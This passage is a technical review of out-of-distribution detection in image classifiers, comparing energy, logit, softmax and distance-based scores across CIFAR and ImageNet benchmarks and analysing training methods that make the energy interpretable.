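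Dietterich and Guyer developed the familiarity hypothesis from such patterns. They proposed that detectors based on logits work mainly because novel images lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them. A network trained to recognise dogs has features for muzzles and fur. A bus activates few of these, so its logit for "dog" is low even if no feature responds to the bus itself.

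They tested this on PASCAL VOC, a dataset in which the outline of each object is marked. They trained a network on eight categories, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. To find out which features respond to the object and not the background, they blurred the object heavily and measured how each activation changed. They then took the novel image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution to that logit with its average contribution for known images of the same predicted class:

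| Effect of blurring the object | Sign of the weight | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Activation rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Activation falls | Negative | 0.130 |
| Activation rises | Positive | 0.050 |

Missing positive evidence accounted for 83% of the total reduction in these four groups. Across all 857 novel images, this kind of feature also accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. Some novel images activated these features more strongly than the average known image, and so had high logits. The blurring left the objects' edges intact, so the method could have missed features that respond to shape.

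Dietterich and Guyer also drew three predictions from the hypothesis, one of which was that hiding a known object should make it look novel. When they blurred the known objects and left the novel ones unblurred, the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. This confirms the prediction but does not favour familiarity over density as the explanation, because photographs with a blurred object in the middle are also rare.

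They also predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. They chose ten classes from CIFAR-100 as known and ten as novel, and added the other 80 to the training set. Although the score still used only the ten known logits, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. The extra classes also meant far more training data, which could have improved the network in other ways.

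Dietterich and Guyer's remaining prediction was that the Mahalanobis distance would do worse than the maximum logit, because it gives weight to features that are irrelevant to the class in question. This distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, after adjusting for how much each feature varies. Using it amounts to fitting a Gaussian density to the features of each class, much as Morteza and Li did. It did much worse than the maximum logit in all five comparisons. On CIFAR-10, for example, its AUROC was 0.597, compared with 0.883 for the maximum logit.

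### Networks that break the expected order

This last result does not hold in general. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared detection scores on 44 ImageNet networks. The Mahalanobis distance had a lower average FPR95 than the energy (42.5% against 53.0%), but its performance varied greatly between networks, and they traced much of this variation to feature norms.

One experiment compared the feature norms of ImageNet images in four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training. In three of them, norms varied widely both between and within classes. In the fourth, which used a training recipe called augreg, they varied little. One of the other three started its final stage of training from the same weights as the augreg network, but used a different learning rate and different image alterations. It ended up slightly more accurate than the augreg network,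 with a very different distribution of norms. Therefore, neither architecture nor accuracy determines how the norms are distributed.

Müller and Hein also measured feature norms for NINCO, a set of photographs screened to exclude ImageNet objects. In a range of networks, these unfamiliar photographs tended to have longer features than ImageNet images. Park and colleagues describe the opposite, and Müller and Hein suggest that the earlier results came from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. Artificial noise did tend to have short features.

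The energy still worked in such transformers. On NINCO, the augreg network's FPR95 was 45.2% with the energy and 56.8% with the maximum softmax probability. For the network that shared its starting weights, the figures were 52.1% and 62.1%. Unfamiliar photographs with longer features than familiar ones can still have a higher energy if their features are less well aligned with the class weight vectors.

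This order can also fail in small networks. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*, examined an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the same design and dataset as in the labelling experiment. OOD images strongly activated its last block of layers, so their norms there were hard to tell apart from those of CIFAR-10 images. The norms one block earlier separated the two groups much more clearly. In the early layers, norms mostly followed the visual complexity of the image, with low values for house numbers and high values for cluttered scenes.

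They then replaced the norm of the last block's features with the norm from a better block, keeping the features' direction unchanged. The energy's average FPR95 fell from 29.7% to 17.6%. This is direct evidence that feature length affects how well the energy works, and that ordinary training produced a length far from the best available. The average FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability also fell, from 50.6% to 35.6%, which would be impossible if softmax cancelled the norm.

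More recent work also suggests that the norm carries useful but unreliable information. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a score based on the curvature of a function of the features. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, partly removing the norm's effect widened the average gap between in-distribution and OOD scores from 0.90 to 1.01 and made the OOD scores less variable. Removing the effect completely made the two groups nearly indistinguishable in curvature and made detection much worse.

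In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) examined the activations just before the network forms its feature vector, when each feature still has a separate activation for every region of the image. Most convolutional networks average these into one number per feature. In a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between familiar images and photographs of textures was consistently larger for the maximum activation than for the average. Calculating the logits from the maxima also separated the energies of the two groups more clearly. This fits the familiarity hypothesis, since a recognisable part of an object should produce a strong response in one region.

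Hassan and colleagues also found that on Swin-B, a transformer, the energy had an average AUROC of 0.62, far below the maximum softmax probability's 0.82. Both scores depend on feature length, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Another possible cause is a shift common to all the logits, which would change only the energy, but they did not test for one.

*BootOOD* (2025) measured both the length and the direction of features in a CIFAR-100 network. Familiar images had longer features than unfamiliar ones, with only a narrow overlap, and their features were also better aligned with some class's weight vector. However, the training objective explicitly favoured long features for familiar images and short ones for artificial outliers. The result therefore shows that both signals can be present at once, but not that ordinary cross-entropy training would produce them.

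The feature norm explains a good deal of the energy's behaviour in some small networks, particularly those trained on CIFAR-10. It explains much less in large ImageNet networks, where the feature vector's direction often accounts for most of that behaviour and the norm can even be larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

### Where familiarity and density part

The length and direction of an image's feature vector together determine how strongly the image activates the features that support a class. We can call this strength familiarity. Familiar images often have high density too, because common kinds of training image contain patterns that the network has learned to recognise, but this is not always so.

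Under any realistic density of photographs, random noise should be much less probable than a photograph of an unfamiliar object. Yet when Vaze and colleagues used the maximum logit of a CIFAR-100 network to detect other inputs, noise was harder to detect than CIFAR-10 photographs, with an AUROC of 0.735 compared with 0.777. The same was true of a stronger network, with 0.789 for noise and 0.832 for the photographs. Noise can apparently activate learned features by accident at least as easily as a real photograph can.

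A density fitted to the features can also classify a short feature vector as familiar when the energy classifies it as unfamiliar. Müller and Hein rescaled a transformer's features for NINCO images without changing their direction. When they halved the length, the Mahalanobis distance classified every image as familiar, and it still did when they shrank the features to zero. When they doubled the length, it rejected every image. By contrast, with zero-mean logits and no biases, L(x) is lowest when the features are zero, so an energy detector would reject such an image before any other.

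Both scores also fail if the network never learned the features that distinguish novel images from familiar ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) measures this limit by training a linear classifier on the features of both groups, with labels for which images are OOD. Real detectors don't have these labels, but even with them the classifier could not fully separate the groups on difficult datasets. Two photographs can have almost the same features even when their densities in pixel space are very different.

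Dietterich and Guyer predict that detection will also fail on images that contain both a familiar object and a novel one. A photograph of a dog beside an unknown machine may be extremely rare, but the dog still activates the features for "dog", so the maximum logit is high and the detector misses the machine. They did not test this, but they recommend locating the objects first and scoring each one separately. Averaging over the regions of the image should reduce the problem, since a dog that fills half the picture contributes only about half as much to each feature as one that fills all of it. Taking the maximum over regions, as Hassan and colleagues do, would let even a small dog activate its features fully, making the machine easier to miss.

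## Benchmark results: when the score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs

AUROC measures how often a score ranks an in-distribution image above an OOD one, so a benchmark can show that the score is useful for telling them apart without showing that it measures density. A score could rank the in-distribution images in the reverse order of their density and still reach an AUROC of 1, as long as they all scored above every OOD image.

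### Early results on CIFAR-10

On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmarks, using the energy instead of the maximum softmax probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. But AUROC fell on some of them, from 0.885 to 0.852 on photographs of textures and from 0.919 to 0.910 on house numbers.

FPR95 and AUROC can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single threshold. In the earlier example, 20 in-distribution images scored from 1 to 20 and five OOD images scored −3, 0, 1.5, 4.5 and 10.5, which gave an FPR95 of 40% and an AUROC of 0.85. Suppose the OOD image at 4.5 drops to 1.5 and the one at 10.5 rises to 20.5. FPR95 improves to 20% because the detector accepts one fewer OOD image, but AUROC falls to 0.78 because the OOD image at 20.5 now ranks above every in-distribution image.

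Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) compared detection scores on a broader set of tests in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on six other datasets. They also ran open-set tests, in which a network learns some of a dataset's classes and the detector has to identify images from the others. No score was best on every test, but the energy and the largest logit tended to do best over five runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to familiar images having longer feature vectors.

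Their training settings make it possible to rule out another explanation, that the energy measures density through a shift common to all the logits. They used gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that fell smoothly from 0.1 over 200 passes through the data, in batches of 128. This amounts to about 78,000 steps at an average rate of about 0.05. The earlier formula implies that less than a hundred-millionth of the initial average weight vector w̄ would survive, assuming that weight decay applied to the classifier head as usual. The mean logit would then be practically the same for every image, and the energy would depend only on the class probabilities. If the energy beats softmax confidence in such a network, it does so by using those probabilities differently.

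### Near and far shifts on ImageNet

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, is a harder test. Burapacheep and Li report results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. The energy did better than the maximum softmax probability on three far-OOD datasets, with an average FPR95 of 38.39% compared with 51.45%. It did slightly worse on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset, with an FPR95 of 60.58% compared with 56.87%, though the AUROCs there were almost identical (0.797 and 0.800).

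*TriScore*, from October 2026, covers the same network but counts OOD images as the positives when it defines FPR95. Yet its FPR95 figures for the energy and softmax confidence agree with Burapacheep and Li's to within 0.1 points, so one of the two papers probably describes the metric incorrectly. AUROC does not depend on which images count as positives.

*TriScore* also tests three other ImageNet networks: RegNet, which is convolutional like ResNet-50, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The AUROCs below are averages of the paper's results on two near-OOD and three far-OOD datasets.

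| Network | OOD images | Energy | Maximum softmax probability | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Near | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50 | Far | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| RegNet | Near | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| RegNet | Far | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Near | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| ViT-B/16 | Far | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Swin-T | Near | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Swin-T | Far | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

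All three scores do worse on near-OOD images in every network. A common shift can't be the main reason, because it doesn't change class probabilities, and softmax confidence also does worse. Low familiarity contrast is a better explanation, since an unknown animal that resembles a known one activates many of the same features.

But the better score differs between near and far shifts only in ResNet-50. The energy does better than softmax confidence on both kinds of image in RegNet and worse on both in the transformers.

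GEN, in the last column, is a generalised form of entropy that uses only the class probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. Yet it does at least as well as the energy in every row. Good results for the energy therefore don't require the network's mean logit to encode a density. Averaged over the four networks, with near and far shifts weighted equally, the energy's AUROC is 0.807, below softmax confidence at 0.823 and GEN at 0.862. The best method that *TriScore* compares uses features as well as logits and reaches 0.871.

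Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, trained networks on 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species. They then sorted unfamiliar species into seven steps of distance, based on how far up the taxonomic tree each one's closest shared ancestor with a training species lies. An unfamiliar bird from the same genus as a known one is one step away, while a plant is much further. They trained the networks from scratch because ImageNet pretraining might have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar species.

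They found that the best type of score depended on the number of steps. For the closest relatives, scores based on logits or class probabilities worked better than distances between features or disagreement among several networks. Their logit score was the largest logit, which is usually close to L(x). Even with logit scores, close relatives are the hardest to detect, because the network classifies them with high confidence as species it was trained on, a problem they call the "familiarity trap".

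An image can also be very close to a familiar one in pixel values. *TriScore* includes ten attacks that alter ImageNet photographs to make a network misclassify them, and seven of these change no pixel by more than 4/255. Against one of them, the basic iterative method, ResNet-50's energy had an AUROC of 0.443, so it ranked the altered photograph as more familiar than an untouched one more often than not. Softmax confidence was close to chance, at 0.523. An attack that strongly activates the features of a wrong class would produce this result without any common shift. It is less clear why RegNet did so much better against the same attack, with 0.723 for the energy and 0.632 for softmax confidence.

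### Architecture and training recipe

In Müller and Hein's tests on NINCO, the energy clearly beat softmax confidence in the augreg transformer, so it does not fail on every transformer. It did poorly on Swin-B in Hassan and colleagues' tests, however, and the ImageNet table might also suggest that it suits convolutional networks and fails on transformers.

Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, add more exceptions. They took ImageNet networks with published weights and tested them on six OOD datasets. These are the FPR95 values for three of the networks:

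| Network | Maximum softmax probability | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50d | 77.82% | 80.26% | 86.06% |
| MobileNetV3 | 74.95% | 66.39% | 64.33% |
| Swin Transformer | 54.19% | 47.94% | 48.67% |

The two convolutional networks, ResNet-50d and MobileNetV3, have nearly the same accuracy (77.2% and 77.9%), but the three scores rank in opposite orders on them. The energy works better than softmax confidence on the Swin Transformer but worse on Swin-T and Swin-B. ResNet-50d is a close variant of ResNet-50, where the energy performed better on far-OOD images. The papers use different OOD datasets, so their results are not fully comparable, but the type of architecture is a poor predictor of which score works best.

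Shijo and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the scores into parts. The log of the maximum softmax probability is the largest logit minus L(x), so L(x) is the largest logit plus a term that grows as that probability falls. Suppose the largest of 1,000 logits is 8. If the other 999 are all 0, the maximum softmax probability is 0.75 and L(x) is 8.29. If they are all 1, the probability falls to 0.52 and L(x) rises to 8.65, so the less certain image counts as more familiar.

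The energy performed poorly for ViT-B/16 on NINCO, with an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 0.724 for the largest logit and 0.781 for softmax confidence. A common shift in the logits changes the largest logit and L(x) by the same amount. The two differ only by the bonus for uncertainty, so the fall from 0.724 to 0.660 must come from the bonus.

The fall from 0.781 to 0.724 is harder to explain. A common shift in the logits may be the cause, since it changes the largest logit but not softmax confidence. This is plausible for transformers because researchers usually train them with variants of Adam, which can leave w̄ far from zero. But the two scores also respond differently to how the other logits are arranged, even when the mean is zero. Testing the explanation would require subtracting each image's mean logit and recalculating the energy. If a common shift caused the fall, the AUROC should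 recover.

Shijo and colleagues also sorted each image's logits from largest to smallest and compared ImageNet with iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, at each rank. In Eva, a large transformer, the 190th and 900th largest logits separated the two datasets about as well as the largest, while the 2nd and 350th barely separated them. In ResNet-50d, the 350th logit also separated them well. Below the largest logit, the direction of the difference also varied between networks. A common shift moves every logit by the same amount, so it is unlikely to produce this pattern by itself. The arrangement of the logits below the largest probably also differs between familiar and unfamiliar images.

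Training can affect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection even when the architecture stays the same. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) describes an experiment in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They used eight OOD datasets, and no detector was best for every recipe. The average AUROC rose with classification accuracy up to the original ResNet recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images.

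Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier varied the architecture, the training method and the number of classes together. They trained convolutional networks and transformers on four datasets, using three training methods. They sorted the out-of-distribution datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the training images in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Because this distance depends on the training data, house numbers are mid-range for a network trained on CIFAR-10 but far for one trained on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset.

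In the convolutional networks, margin-based scores performed best on near shifts, and scores based on feature geometry caught up as the shifts grew. In the transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector remained after approximating it with the main directions of variation in the training data.

They then tested whether the features alone could predict which detectors would work by measuring neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point that lines up with that class's weight vector. These measurements correlated with the detectors' rankings for all three training methods, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.70.

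They also trained a predictor on one convolutional architecture, VGG-13, and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for another, ResNet-18, without showing it any OOD images. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. This measure favors a shortlist because it counts only the best member, but the result is still good evidence that a detector's success depends systematically on the learned features. The result covers many scores and is not specific to the energy.

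### Offsets between classes

Some classes might have high logits on almost every image, which would lower the energy largely regardless of the image. *TriScore* tries to correct for this by averaging each class's logit over at most 5,000 in-distribution images, then subtracting that average from the class's logit before calculating the energy.

The correction changed the average AUROC across the four networks and five OOD datasets only slightly, from 0.818 to 0.813. AUROC fell most in ResNet-50. On the two near-OOD datasets, it dropped from 0.797 to 0.774 (NINCO) and from 0.721 to 0.681 (SSB-Hard). In Swin-T, it rose on all five datasets, by at most 0.006.

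The correction subtracts the same 1,000 class offsets from the logits of every image. Unless the offsets are all equal, this changes the class probabilities, so cross-entropy determines the differences between offsets, although it does not determine a shift common to all the logits. An offset can also contain useful information. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and a photograph of one breed probably raises the logits of many others. Those classes would then have high average logits, and subtracting the averages would make every dog look less familiar.

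On ViT-B/16, the correction only raised the AUROC on NINCO from 0.660 to 0.663, so constant class offsets are not what makes the energy fail there. The correction does not test for a shift that is common to all classes but varies from image to image.

### A classifier for diseased leaves

Most benchmarks use training sets with very varied images, but many practical classifiers have a narrow job. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, took an 18-layer residual network with ImageNet weights and trained it further to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes, four diseases and healthy. The full dataset had 15,675 images. The network reached a balanced accuracy of 93.4%, but neither score detected unfamiliar images reliably:

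| OOD images | AUROC, maximum softmax probability | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.482 | 0.516 |
| Textures | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Flowers | 0.415 | 0.404 |

Shah expected cars to be the easiest to detect, since they look nothing like leaves, but both scores were close to chance on them. Both were worse than chance on flowers, so a flower usually scored as more familiar than an apple leaf. Any reasonable density for photographs of apple leaves should be extremely low for a picture of a car.

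The two columns show softmax confidence and the energy failing on the same images by about the same amount. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change softmax confidence, so such a shift is not needed to explain the energy's failure. We would also expect the columns to be similar if the mean logit is near zero and the logits below the largest are roughly equal, because the two scores then rank images in the same order.

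Low familiarity contrast could explain the failure. A network that only has to recognise spots, discoloration and powdery patches might detect many of them on flowers. Alternatively, the features could differ clearly between cars and leaves, but in ways that the five class weight vectors ignore. Shah also trained a version on the same leaf images with five separate yes-or-no outputs instead of softmax, and scored images by the largest output. This raised the AUROC for flowers to 0.794, so the training images contain enough information for a much better detector. But retraining changed both the features and the outputs, so we can't tell from this result which of them caused the failure.

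### Differences that the classifier head ignores

The head can produce the same logits for two very different feature vectors. Suppose a network has three features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The feature vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 50) both give logits of 3 and 1, and so an L(x) of 3.13. The third feature could strongly indicate that an image is unfamiliar, but no score based only on the logits can use it.

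Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) prove more generally in *FEVER-OOD* that two inputs have exactly the same energy if the difference between their feature vectors lies in the null space of the head, the set of directions that its weights map to zero. The dimension of the null space is at least the number of features minus the number of classes. Shah's network has 512 features and five classes, so at least 507 independent directions have no effect on any logit.

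Isaac-Medina and colleagues show that if the features move a distance d at right angles to the head's null space, the logits move by at least d times the head's smallest non-zero singular value. When that value is small, even a large move in such a direction can leave the energy almost the same.

The size of the null space does not explain the ImageNet results, however. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its head ignores at least 1,048 directions. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T have 768 features, fewer than the number of classes, so their heads need not ignore any direction completely. Yet the energy did better in ResNet-50. Ignored directions also affect every score based on the logits, including GEN, which did well in both transformers.

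They are more likely to be a problem for networks with narrow training data. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied eight such datasets, including satellite images, tissue samples and photographs of food. The images in each dataset look alike in ways that have nothing to do with their class. When a network is trained on satellite images, a feature that distinguishes them from X-rays does not help reduce the cross-entropy loss, and weight decay tends to remove such features. For six of the eight datasets, the trained network's 2,048-dimensional features varied along roughly as many dimensions as there were classes.

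Their argument about the energy rests on how slowly it can change. The gradient of L(x) with respect to the logits is the vector of class probabilities, whose length is at most one, so L(x) cannot change by more than the logits do. Let δ be the difference between the feature vectors of a familiar and an unfamiliar image. Split it into a part δ₁ along the main class directions and a remainder δ₂. Then

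change in L(x) ≤ ‖W‖ |δ₁| + η |δ₂|,

where ‖W‖ is the most that the head can stretch any vector and η is the most that it can stretch one outside the class directions. If the two images look alike along the class directions and the head barely responds to the rest, their energies must be close. The same reasoning applies to softmax confidence, with a slightly different constant.

Yang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks that started from ImageNet weights. They used OOD images from other domains and, as a harder test, images from classes in the same domain that they had left out of training. The table gives average AUROCs over the eight datasets:

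| Score | Other domains | Left-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.817 | 0.729 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.810 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.912 | 0.724 |
| Distance to nearest training features | 0.874 | 0.722 |

On images from other domains, the energy and softmax confidence again do almost equally well, so there is no sign of a harmful common shift. The distance scores do much better with the same features, so the features must contain information that the logits lose or that the energy uses badly. Ignored directions probably account for some of the difference. In the six datasets with the most compressed features, OOD images had a larger component outside the class directions than familiar images in 28 of 30 tests. But distance scores also flag images that lie too far out along a class direction, whereas L(x) scores them as especially familiar. The averages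 do not show how much each effect contributes.

The features themselves had also lost some information. Yang and colleagues trained further networks to predict both the classes and part of the output of DINOv2, a model trained on a wide range of images. This raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC on other domains from 0.912 to 0.956 and the energy's from 0.817 to 0.854. The Mahalanobis distance in DINOv2's own features reached 0.996. A better score could therefore recover some of the information that the energy misses, but recovering the rest requires better features.

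For left-out classes in the same domain, changing the score hardly helps. All eight scores that Yang and colleagues tried on the ordinary ResNet-50 networks had average AUROCs between 0.704 and 0.737. A shift common to all the logits would not have affected softmax confidence, and the distance scores should have done better than the others if the problem were feature directions that the classifier ignores, so neither is likely to be the main problem. The averages fit two other explanations equally well. An unfamiliar type of tissue may activate the same features as the known types, or the network may never have learned the features that would set it apart.

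## Training methods that fix the value, and what it then means

Cross-entropy does not determine L(x) because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits leaves the loss unchanged. A training method can fix L(x) by adding a term that does change under this shift, or by restricting the network so that it can no longer shift the logits freely. The table lists four methods.

| Method | Change to ordinary training | L(x) at the optimum |
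|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Also maximise log p(x) | log p(x) + constant |
| Energy-bounded fine-tuning | Penalise high energy on training images and low energy on outliers | Rises in a straight line with the chance that x is not an outlier |
| Fixed-length features | Give all feature and class vectors length 1 | Log density of the features + constant, if they have the assumed distribution |
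| z-loss | Add a small multiple of L(x)² | 0 |

Only joint training aims at the density of the input.

### Training the energy to be a density

Grathwohl and colleagues train the class probabilities with cross-entropy and also maximise log p(x), which equals L(x) − log Z. Nobody can compute Z for images, but training needs only the gradient of log Z with respect to the weights. This is the average gradient of L(x′) over images x′ drawn from the density that the network currently defines, so

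gradient of log p(x) = gradient of L(x) − average gradient of L(x′).

A step raises L at a training image and lowers it at images that the network currently treats as probable. On average, the two effects cancel once the network's density matches the data's. Adding a different amount to the logits of each input would upset this balance, so the objective determines L(x) up to a single constant. (The printed algorithm adds L(x) − L(x′) to the cross-entropy loss, and minimising that sum would do the opposite. The sign should be reversed.)

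The difficult part is drawing x′. The method starts from an existing image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that increases L, adding a little random noise each time:

x′ ← x′ + (α/2) × gradient of L(x′) with respect to the pixels + noise.

This procedure samples from the network's density if it runs for enough steps, the step size α shrinks over time and the noise has variance α. Grathwohl and colleagues used 20 steps per training iteration, starting from one of 10,000 stored earlier samples or, 5% of the time, from uniform noise. They kept α at 2 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of the required 1.41. They acknowledge that this is no longer a valid sampler. With so little noise, it mostly moves towards images with high L.

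Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an iteration of ordinary training, and training took about 36 hours on one GPU. Training regularly diverged and had to be restarted with different settings. The finished network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture trained without the density term.

### Why the trained density detects badly

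These are AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The figures for the ordinary network come from Liu and colleagues, and the rest come from Grathwohl and colleagues.

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, log p(x) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Joint training, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Joint training, maximum softmax probability | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
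| Ordinary network, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Liu and colleagues why the energy beats the trained log density. This question compares two networks with different functions L(x), and only one of them was trained with an objective that fixed L(x).

After gradient descent, an ordinary network's L(x) should depend almost entirely on its class probabilities, and therefore on evidence for the known classes. A density also has to reflect everything else that makes an image common or rare. Grathwohl and colleagues found that, of the images generated by their jointly trained network, the 100 with the highest log p(x) were all cars. Within each class, the images with the highest log p(x) had white backgrounds and those with the lowest had colourful ones, although a plain background is little evidence of whether the object in front of it belongs to a known class.

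The crude sampler may also have produced a poor density. This can't be the whole explanation, since models that calculate their density exactly can still give OOD images higher densities than in-distribution ones. Grathwohl and colleagues credit Nalisnick and colleagues with showing this in 2018. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that PixelCNN++, which also calculates its density exactly, has an AUROC of 0.071 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

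Even a perfect density can rank unusual inputs above real samples. Suppose that an image consists of 3,072 independent pixel values, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The image with the highest density has every pixel at zero, and its log density is about 1,536 higher than a typical sample's. Yet samples almost never come near it, because their distance from zero is nearly always close to 55. A detector that used the exact density would therefore rate the all-zero image as more familiar than every real sample. It would also rate images whose pixels had half the correct standard deviation as more familiar than real samples, since their log density would be about 1,152 higher than a typical sample's.

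Grathwohl and colleagues also tested constant images. Glow's AUROC was 0.0, so it gave constant images a higher density than nearly all CIFAR-10 photographs. The jointly trained network's AUROC was 0.51, which is about chance.

They proposed scoring such cases by how quickly log p(x) changes around the image, reasoning that an image with high density but little probability around it should sit on a steep slope. This raised the jointly trained network's AUROC to 0.83 on house numbers and 0.82 on CIFAR-100, still below the AUROC from its softmax confidence. The score would not help in the bell-curve example, because the slope is zero at the peak, so the all-zero image would again look the most familiar.

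*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* also applied its equivalence between density and noise detection by training a classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. The classifier's loss fell almost to zero within a few passes through the data, and it detected noise perfectly. On seven other OOD datasets, its average AUROC was 0.459, slightly worse than chance.

It did much better than PixelCNN++ on house numbers (0.712) and much worse on photographs of classrooms (0.347 compared with 0.890), although the two scores would rank images identically if both models were ideal. Uniform noise almost never looks like a photograph, so learning to reject noise leaves the scores of unfamiliar photographs largely arbitrary.

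### Energy margins on training images and outliers

Liu and colleagues avoid both Z and the sampling. They fine-tune a trained classifier on its original images and a large set of unrelated ones, the auxiliary outliers, with the loss

cross-entropy + λ [max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²],

where each term is an average over examples and λ is 0.1. A training image incurs a penalty if its energy is above m_in, and an outlier incurs one if its energy is below m_out. Fine-tuning for ten passes took about six minutes on one GPU.

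The paper gives inconsistent values for the margins. The main text lists −3, −5 and −7 as candidates for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out as −5 for both. The appendix must be right. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, a network could give every image an energy of −10 without penalty, so the loss would not force it to separate in-distribution images from outliers.

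*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* works out what the energy means at the optimum. Imagine mixing the training images and the outliers, and let p be the probability that an example at x came from the training distribution. Between the margins, the expected penalty at x is

p (E − m_in)² + (1 − p)(m_out − E)².

Setting the derivative with respect to E to zero gives

E(x) = p m_in + (1 − p) m_out.

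The best energy is a weighted average of the two margins. Changing the sign gives the form in the paper's Theorem 3:

−E(x) = p (m_out − m_in) − m_out.

Cross-entropy does not interfere, because a common shift can set E(x) freely. With Liu and colleagues' margins for CIFAR-10,

L(x) = 18p + 5.

After fine-tuning, L(x) is 14 for an input that is equally likely to be a training image or an outlier, and 21.2 for one with a 90% chance of being a training image. It approaches 23 for inputs that are almost certainly training images and 5 for those that are almost certainly outliers. L(x) has no such meaning before fine-tuning, so the 11.19 in the two-image example did not mean that the CIFAR-10 image had a 34% chance of being a training image.

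### A comparison with the chosen outliers

The energy is now an estimate of something definite, but p is not the density of x. Liu and colleagues' loss gives equal weight to the two sets of images, so

p = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

where p_in and p_out are the densities of the training images and the outliers. Suppose that an image is nine times as dense under p_in as under p_out, which makes p 0.9 and L(x) 21.2. If we then switch to outliers among which this kind of image is nine times as common, p falls to 0.5 and L(x) to 14. The image is exactly as common in the training distribution as before.

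For detection, comparing two densities can be better than using one. If the OOD inputs at test time come from the same distribution as the outliers, no other score can do better than p, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced the average FPR95 from 33.01% to 3.32% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 47.55% on CIFAR-100. Their outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied web collection, and their test datasets were different.

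The theorem also predicts that the energy should behave much like the output of a classifier trained to recognise outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested this with outliers from OpenImages, another large photograph collection, after the creators of Tiny Images had withdrawn it. One of the networks had an eleventh class for outliers, and the paper scored images in two ways, by the probability that they did not belong to this class and by the largest probability of a known class. These are FPR95 values for CIFAR-10:

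| Training and score | House numbers | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum softmax probability | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Energy-bounded, energy | 10.4% | 0.2% | 65.6% | 18.6% |
| Outlier class, probability of not being an outlier | 2.4% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
| Outlier class, largest known-class probability | 7.5% | 6.3% | 55.2% | 16.5% |

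The averages for the energy and the outlier probability are almost the same, as the theorem predicts, although they differ on individual datasets. Both detect faces far better than ordinary softmax confidence does, but do worse on CIFAR-100. If CIFAR-100 photographs resemble CIFAR-10 more than OpenImages, a correct estimate of p will be high for them. The largest known-class probability avoids this problem because it also falls when the network splits probability among several known classes.

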